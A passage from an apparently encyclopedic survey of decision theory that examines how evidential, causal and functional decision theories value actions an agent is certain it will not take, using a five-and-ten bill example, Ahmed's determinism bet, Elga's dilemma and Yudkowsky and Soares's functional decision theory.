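- today's toss should have probability 1/2 of landing heads given Past, since the tosses are independent.

These demands are incompatible. Moving along by one day turns Past into "heads today and Past", and turns "heads today and Future" into Future. If the move makes no difference, the relative probabilities must match:

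P(Past) / P(heads today and Future) = P(heads today and Past) / P(Future),

where every probability is conditional on "Past or Future". Multiplying out gives

P(Past) × P(Future) = P(heads today and Past) × P(heads today and Future).

Each factor on the right is at most as large as the corresponding factor on the left, so corresponding factors must be equal. Given Past, today's toss then has probability 1 of landing heads, not 1/2. Myrvold describes a limiting procedure that preserves independence. However, it gives Past a probability of 2/3 in the first comparison, where the alternative is "heads today and Future", and 1/3 in the same comparison a day later. He prefers to leave these probabilities undefined and keep both symmetries.

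A similar conflict arises in geometry. Pruss (2012), in *Hausdorff Paradox and conditional probabilities*, considers a point chosen at random inside a solid ball. Rotating the ball should not change any conditional probability. The surface of a smaller ball with the same center has zero volume, and so does every set of points on it. In the standard theory, every such set thus counts as an event and needs a probability conditional on the point lying on that surface. But a theorem of Felix Hausdorff, which uses the axiom of choice, implies that no assignment of probabilities to all those sets stays the same under every rotation. Allowing every nonempty set as a condition therefore introduces a bias towards some directions.

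Infinitesimal probabilities also conflict with symmetry. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson asked whether a fair coin tossed infinitely many times could have an infinitesimal probability, x, of landing heads every time. The probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads should also be x, because that sequence differs from the full one only in starting later. But all the tosses land heads only if the first does too, which has probability 1/2, so x = x / 2. The only solution is x = 0, so x cannot be infinitesimal.

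Hájek has raised the problem that a set of outcomes can be too large for a given system of infinitesimals to assign each outcome a positive probability. If every outcome has positive probability, adding outcomes to a set one at a time raises the set's probability at each step, so there must be at least as many different probabilities as outcomes. But for any system of infinitesimals, mathematicians can describe a set with more outcomes than the system has numbers.

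None of these arguments applies to the example of the three bills, which has five outcomes. The agent can list a probability for each one. No symmetry requires the probability of taking the five to equal half of itself, and the example doesn't require assigning probabilities to every subset of a sphere. With finitely many outcomes, suitable Popper functions always exist, and so do the matching layers and infinitesimals.

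An agent with few options may still have to consider many possible outcomes. When choosing between two bills, for example, it might be uncertain about a continuous quantity, such as a future price. Halpern notes that game theorists often need infinitely many possibilities even for finite games, because they have to model what each player believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. The agent can still limit itself to conditioning on its available actions and the evidence it might receive. Myrvold's argument is strongest against those who want a probability given every null proposition, and an agent with few options needs only a few such probabilities. If we followed his treatment of the endless coin and left the ten's value undefined, the agent couldn't compare the bills.

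Easwaran raised a different objection to infinitesimals in 2014, which applies to finite cases too. He argued that they make distinctions that don't exist in anyone's credences. In an example of Halpern's that fits this objection, two unlikely events each have probability ε. They are independent if the probability that both occur is ε², but not if it is ε³. The two assignments rank all bets with real-number payoffs identically, so no preference between such bets could show which assignment an agent has. Layers avoid this excess detail, and for the three bills a Popper function has all the detail the agent needs.

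### What taking the other bill would show

Even an agent with well-founded conditional probabilities can make the wrong choice. Suppose the agent in the cosmic-ray example becomes certain that no fault will occur, and so assigns probability zero to taking the ten. If it still thinks that only a fault could make it take the ten, its second layer should assign probability 1 to a fault. Taking the ten is then worth 2, as before, so the agent takes the five.

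This value is what the agent should expect on learning, to its surprise, that it had taken the ten, so it isn't arbitrary. Joyce says explicitly that a Popper function represents only this kind of expectation. He notes that Frank Döring had independently proposed using these functions in Jeffrey's theory, largely to make sense of thoughts such as "if only I had done A". Joyce agrees with the proposal but rejects that reason for it, because such a thought is about what the action would have caused. His own representation theorem allows both readings, because a causal decision theorist can replace the axiom that makes the probabilities under a supposition form a Popper function and keep the rest of the theorem.

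## Evaluating actions by causal supposition

CDT considers only what taking the ten would bring about, and ignores what it would reveal about the agent's circuits. An agent can ask what would happen if it took the ten without asking how likely it is to do so. But one of the best-known versions of CDT still divides by a probability that can be zero, so it can have missing values too.

### Lewis's formula

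In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis built a version of CDT on *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present action. Exactly one is true, and the agent's choice doesn't affect which. As Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, sets it out, the theory values an action A at

U(A) = sum over K of C(K) × V(A and K),

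where K ranges over the dependency hypotheses, C is the agent's credence and V is evidential expected utility.

Suppose the agent with the two bills thinks that the condition of one bill has nothing to do with the condition of the other. It then has four dependency hypotheses:

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | The five would pay | The ten would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bills are genuine | 0.855 | 5 | 10 |
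| Only the five is genuine | 0.095 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the ten is genuine | 0.045 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither is genuine | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier tables covered only the bill that the agent takes. These credences cover both bills, so an agent that is certain it will take the five can still have them. But Lewis's formula uses V(ten and both genuine), which is an average weighted by credences conditional on "the agent takes the ten and both bills are genuine". That condition has credence zero, as do the corresponding conditions for the other three rows, so the formula assigns no value to taking the ten.

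Lewis therefore has to assume that "A and K" has positive credence whenever K does, which is a stronger condition than full support. In the cosmic-ray example, the agent gives positive credence to taking each bill, and EDT assigns the ten a value of 2. But the agent is almost certain that there is no fault and gives zero credence to taking the ten without one, so Lewis's formula leaves the value of the ten undefined.

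Lewis defended his assumption by objecting to absolute certainty, which he wrote amounts to a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what". If the agent avoids such certainty, Lewis's formula does better than EDT. Once the agent gives any positive credence to taking the ten with sound circuits, V(ten and no fault) is 10. The formula weights this value by the probability of no fault, 0.999999, so the ten is worth 9.999992. EDT gives a similar result only if the agent takes the ten at random much more often than faults make it do so.

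The defense is weaker for agents whose certainty doesn't come from stubbornness. An agent that knows its own code and input would have to doubt one of them, or a piece of mathematics, just to make the formula work. Listwa (2018), in *The Faulty Signal Problem*, adds the case of someone looking back on a past decision, who can sensibly ask what the other option would have caused even if she has no doubt about what she did.

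In the example of the bills, the agent could avoid the problem by using the payoff that each hypothesis already states for the ten, instead of calculating V. This doesn't work if the hypothesis leaves the payoff partly to chance, because Lewis uses the agent's conditional credences to represent the chances.

Howard Sobel's version of CDT takes the chances as given. For each possible world v and action A, a function T states how likely each world w would be to come about, according to the chances in v, if the agent did A. The value of A is

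U(A) = sum over v of C(v) × (sum over w of T(w; v, A) × V(w)).

T can have a value at v even if the agent does something else in v, so null actions cause no trouble.

Lewis thought the two theories hardly differed, since T could be replaced by the agent's credences conditional on A and on the hypothesis true in v. Rabinowicz objects that T may have a value when the conditional credence is undefined. There may even be no possible world in which the agent does A and the hypothesis is true, and then the conditional credence is undefined even if the agent gives every possibility positive credence.

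Lewis could insist that each hypothesis be compatible with every action. But Rabinowicz shows that this conflicts with *centering*, a principle Sobel wanted to leave open. According to centering, if the agent does A in world u, then u is certain to be what would come about if it did A. If the agent does A in u, and the same hypothesis is true in u and v, then T must put all its weight on u in both worlds, so under that hypothesis the result of doing A isn't a matter of chance. Lewis replied in a letter that he rejected centering for chances. A fair coin that is going to land heads would land heads if tossed, but its chance of landing heads is still 50%.

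Listwa's counterexample doesn't involve chance, so this reply doesn't cover it. Bill has a remote control that sends signals back in time. It has two buttons, A and B, and if it has short-circuited, both of them send the B-signal. Listwa compares two worlds:

| World | If Bill pressed A | If Bill pressed B |
|---|---|---|
| Bill presses A and the remote works | A-signal | B-signal, from a remote that has short-circuited |
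| Bill presses B and the remote has short-circuited | B-signal | B-signal |

The two worlds have different dependency hypotheses because pressing A would have different results in them. In the first world, pressing B would lead to the second. There is no world in which Bill presses B and the first world's hypothesis is true. If there were, pressing B in it would lead to the second world, as the hypothesis requires. But if Bill presses B in a world, pressing B leads to that same world, so it would have to be the second world, where the hypothesis is false.

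"Bill presses B and the first hypothesis is true" is therefore impossible. As Listwa points out, giving every possible world positive credence doesn't help, and neither does using a Popper function, because Popper functions are meant for conditions that could be true. The example is exotic, but Lewis accepted that causes could work backwards in time. The example also has a clear causal answer, since the table gives the result of pressing B.

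### Moving probability to the nearest worlds

Robert Stalnaker had suggested a more direct approach in a 1972 letter to Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The agent should use the probability of the counterfactual "if I did A, S would be true". On Stalnaker's analysis, this counterfactual is true if S is true in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A. Unlike a material conditional, it isn't automatically true when the agent does something else.

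The approach runs into difficulty with chance, because it may be neither true nor false that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it. Joyce's version of CDT instead uses *imaging*, which Lewis introduced in 1976. To suppose A, the agent goes through the possible worlds one at a time:

- If it does A in a world, it leaves that world's probability where it is.
- If it doesn't, it moves the probability to the nearest world in which it does A, or divides it among several such worlds.

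Conditioning on A would instead discard every world in which the agent doesn't do A and scale up the rest. If the agent is certain it will take the five, conditioning on taking the ten leaves no worlds to scale up. Imaging still works because it moves all the probability to worlds in which the agent takes the ten, which requires no division. If the nearest such world always has both bills in the same condition as before, the ten pays $10 in worlds with a total probability of 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.9, so it is worth $9. The five is still worth $4.75.

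Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, notes that imaging on an action leaves the probability of S unchanged if the agent is certain that the action has no causal influence on S. So when the walker with the umbrella supposes that she leaves it behind, she can keep the probability of rain at 0.73 and value leaving it behind at 2.73.

Imaging needs a similarity ordering, which ranks worlds by their nearness to a given world. The agent's credences don't determine this ordering. The mathematics allows an ordering in which the nearest world where the agent takes the ten always contains a counterfeit ten, and the ten would then be worth 0. To exclude such an ordering, the agent has to judge that picking up a bill doesn't change whether it is genuine.

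Apparently reasonable choices can disagree. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, describes a $50 ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. A reliable oracle has already told the agent that the coin will land tails. If imaging follows the coin's chances, then buying the ticket leads to heads half the time, and the ticket is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25,

whatever the oracle says. Centering corrects this only for worlds in which the agent buys the ticket. If p is the agent's credence that it will buy, the ticket is worth 25 − 75p. For an agent that is certain it won't buy, p is 0 and the ticket still looks like a bargain.

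Gallow proposes keeping everything that is causally independent of the choice as it is in each world. The coin then lands tails whether or not the agent buys, and the ticket is worth −50. This rule works for null actions because it doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to buy.

Gallow also considers a case similar to the two bills. You can have $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should still take the $100. If you did, the oracle would have been wrong or would have told you something else, or you would be misremembering what it told you. Gallow contrasts this with a rule of Stern's, which holds the foreknowledge fixed while you suppose an action. If the oracle had announced that you would take the $100, then under Stern's rule you would evaluate the other option by supposing that you take only the $1 and also take only the $100. It is unclear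 what would happen if you did both, so the option again has no clear value.

To suppose a null action, an agent must set aside its certainty that it will do something else, along with any prediction that implies this, but it doesn't have to change its beliefs. Gallow stresses that imaging is a way of evaluating actions, and that an agent should never use it to update its beliefs.

### Interventions on a causal model

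The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causal beliefs with equations instead of nearby worlds. A *causal model* has an equation for each variable, showing how the variable depends on its direct causes. For the two bills, the equations could be:

- Five = 1 with probability 0.95, and 0 otherwise.
- Ten = 1 with probability 0.9, and 0 otherwise.
- Action = "takes the five".
- Payoff = 5 × Five if the agent takes the five, and 10 × Ten if it takes the ten.

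Conditioning on "takes the ten" contradicts the equation for Action. An *intervention* deletes that equation, sets Action to "takes the ten" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The payoff becomes 10 × Ten, which has an expected value of 9. The calculation does not use the probability of taking the ten.

The cosmic-ray example works the same way. Its equation for Action makes the agent take the ten only after a fault. Deleting the equation removes this dependence, so the chance of a fault remains one in a million and taking the ten is worth 9.999992.

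*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) also describes CDT as intervening on the agent's action. Its formal version of EDT leaves out any action with probability zero. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the five therefore takes it, because there is no other action to compare it with.

An intervention gives the right answer only if the equation for Payoff is correct for the ten, which the agent may never have taken. Suppose the agent has taken the five a thousand times and recorded the results. A model in which the ten pays 10 × Ten fits these records perfectly, and so does a model in which the ten always pays nothing. The agent can't estimate the ten's payoff from its records, because they contain no cases of taking the ten. If it instead fills in the equation with its own credences conditional on taking the ten, it again has to divide zero by zero.

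Watching other people spend ten-dollar bills would help if the agent can assume that the same equation applies to its own choice. That assumption is usually safe for money, but it does not follow from the agent's records or its credences about its own action. As in the five-and-ten problem, an agent with a false belief about the ten may never test that belief.

CDT does prevent a different error. If the agent starts with a correct causal model, becoming certain that it will take the five doesn't remove the model's equation for taking the ten. The agent can still see that the ten is better, so it has no reason to take the five as predicted.

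### A broken law or a different past

Deleting the equation for Action seems harmless in a model of two bills, but less so in a model of a whole universe with deterministic laws. In such a universe, the past and the laws imply that the agent takes the five, so a world in which it takes the ten must have a different past or different laws. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest such worlds match the actual past until shortly before the choice, when a "small miracle", such as one neuron firing when it otherwise wouldn't have, leads the agent to act differently.

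Arif Ahmed devised a bet that exploits this. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, determines that the agent will keep its hand down. The agent bets by raising its hand or keeping it down, for the following payoffs, as Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives them:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its hand | $10 | −$1 |
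| Keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent is certain of determinism, it knows that P is true exactly when it keeps its hand down. Raising its hand is therefore sure to lose $1, and keeping it down is sure to win $1. But P is about the past, which the agent can't affect, so CDT uses the agent's credence in P, c, to evaluate both acts. It values raising its hand at 11c − 1 and keeping it down at 11c − 10. The first value is higher whatever c is, so CDT recommends raising its hand, which is sure to lose $1.

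If the agent is certain it will keep its hand down, c is 1. Raising its hand is then a null action, and CDT values it at $10. The agent would get that $10 only in a world where its arm goes up in violation of the laws of nature. If Lewis's formula uses the ratio formula, it leaves the action's value undefined, because "raises its hand and P is true" has credence zero.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* presents the bet as a refutation of CDT and answers several objections. One objection is that the agent should ignore two of the payoffs in the table because they are impossible. The paper replies that CDT itself gives them weight. Another objection is that the bet is just Newcomb's puzzle with an infallible predictor, where many people accept CDT's advice to take both boxes. The paper replies that even defenders of CDT preferred to keep the hand down when they heard about this bet, and that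 believing in determinism is much less strange than believing in a supernatural predictor.

The paper also gives a version without determinism. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past, and suppose that the laws make the agent 80% confident that Q is true exactly when it keeps its hand down. Raising its hand pays $3 if Q is true and −$1 if it isn't, while keeping it down pays $1 or −$3. CDT again prefers raising the hand, although this has an average payoff of

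0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2,

compared with 0.2 for keeping it down. Every combination can have positive probability here, so the dispute is not only about how to suppose something that is certain to be false. It is also about whether an agent should ignore what its action reveals about the past.

Some philosophers would hold the laws fixed and let the past vary instead. That gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet, because if the agent raised its hand, P would have been false. But Kment describes a similar bet on whether the laws, combined with the actual state of the world yesterday, determine that the agent will keep its hand down. If the agent holds the laws fixed when it supposes either action, CDT again recommends the bet that is sure to lose.

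Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a general dilemma, which Fusco reconstructs. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true. Let H be the proposition that the past was such that, according to D, the agent raises its hand. Consider two problems:

- *Bet on the theory:* raising its hand pays the agent $10 if D is true, and keeping it down pays $10 if D is false.
- *Newcomb bet:* the agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever it does, and another $1,000 if it keeps its hand down.

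It seems that the agent should raise its hand in the bet on the theory. CDT is committed to keeping it down in the Newcomb bet, since this adds $1,000 whatever the past was like. Suppose the agent is certain of D and H, and so certain that it will raise its hand. Raising it is worth $10 in the bet on the theory and $1,000,000 in the Newcomb bet. To value keeping it down, the agent must suppose that either D or H is false:

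| What the agent gives up | Keeping its hand down in the bet on the theory | Keeping its hand down in the Newcomb bet |
|---|---|---|
| The theory D | $10 | $1,001,000 |
| The past H | $0 | $1,000 |

If the agent gives up D, it has no reason to prefer betting on a theory it is certain is true. If it gives up H, it raises its hand in the Newcomb bet, as EDT recommends. It could also give up D with probability r and H otherwise. With these payoffs, any r above 0.999 and below 1 leads it to bet on the theory and keep its hand down. But CDT recommends keeping the hand down however small the bonus for doing so, and for any r below 1, a small enough bonus leads the agent to raise its hand instead.

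Elga's proof extends this to agents that are uncertain of D. On the supposition that the agent raises its hand, let a be the probability that D and H are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. On the supposition that it keeps its hand down, let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false. The agent raises its hand in the bet on the theory only if a > d + f. It keeps its hand down in the Newcomb bet, however small the bonus, only if a + b ≤ d. If it did both, b + f would be less than zero, which is impossible.

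Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent has the same credences in both problems when it acts. The payoffs can change what an agent expects itself to do, and so what it believes about the past. In Fusco's example, an agent starts with the same credences in two problems and ends with different ones. She is in Hoboken, and is 75% confident that a very good predictor expected her to stay there. In the first problem, the predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted that she would go. Staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, and as she leans towards staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In the second, the predictor has already paid her $20 if it predicted that she would stay, and going earns her another $5. She should go, and as she leans towards going, she becomes more confident that she didn't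 get the $20.

This is a good answer for an agent that starts out undecided, but it doesn't help one that was certain from the beginning. Fusco's agents revise their beliefs using probabilities conditional on each action, so they can't move away from an action that has probability 1. The table for the two bets still applies to them.

Kment revises CDT instead. On this view, an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each action on the assumption that the action is compatible with those facts. In Ahmed's bet, raising the hand is then worth −1 and keeping it down is worth 1. Kment shows that the theory agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine its action, and with a standard form of CDT when it is certain that they don't. In other cases, an action's value is a weighted average.

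Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five, which makes taking the ten a null action, and is 90% confident that the past and the laws determine this choice. Taking the ten is compatible with the unaffected facts only in the remaining 10% of cases. Kment's theory conditions on those cases and assigns the ten a value of 9, and it would do so even if their probability were one in a million. But if the agent is certain that the past and the laws determine its choice, the probability that taking the ten is compatible with the unaffected facts is zero, and the theory assigns the ten no value. The agent no longer needs some credence that it will take the ten, but it does need some credence that it could do so without changing the past or the laws. The evaluator that Soares and Fallenstein imagined has no such credence, because it knows that the agent and its environment are deterministic.

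### Supposing a different output of the same algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares developed *functional decision theory* (FDT) for agents that may face predictors or copies of themselves. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. To evaluate an action, it supposes that the function outputs that action, and changes everything that depends on the output to match.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A CDT agent defects, because its choice doesn't affect the other player and defecting adds 1 in either case. An FDT agent supposes that the function both players compute outputs "cooperate". It then expects 2, compared with 1 if the function outputs "defect", so it cooperates.

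Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They distinguish this from a mere correlation, such as when a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An EDT agent avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, but an FDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke, because the lesion doesn't compute or predict its decision.

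In the example with the two bills, FDT gives the same answer as an intervention on the agent's action. The agent supposes that its function outputs "take the ten", keeps its opinions about counterfeits, and values the ten at 9. It can do this even if it is certain that the function outputs "take the five".

However, if a function outputs "take the five" for some input, this is a mathematical truth. It is logically possible for the agent's arm to violate the laws of physics, but there is no possible world in which the same function gives a different output for the same input. Imaging therefore has no world to move the probability to. Ordinary logic doesn't help either, because everything follows from a contradiction, which is how the proof-based agents could prove that the ten pays 0.

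FDT therefore needs an account of *counterpossible* reasoning, which starts from a logically impossible assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory account exists and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider having the agent suppose instead that it uses a different function, which is possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's puzzle has predicted the output of the agent's actual function. To connect the prediction with the choice, the agent would have to suppose that the predictor treated the actual function as if it had the other function's output, which brings back the impossible assumption.

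Some proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) regard the difficulty of reasoning from impossible assumptions as technical. Mathematicians can reason about a conjecture without knowing whether it is true, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People are also fairly good at judging how a prediction depends on what they decide. An FDT agent only needs to handle impossible assumptions about its own output.

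The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its output. An agent that has already proved that its function outputs "take the five" is more like someone asked to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. It has to decide which other mathematical facts would change. The output of an exact copy of its program clearly would. FDT also needs a rule for predictors that use a rough model of the agent and for programs that give the same output for different reasons, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide one.
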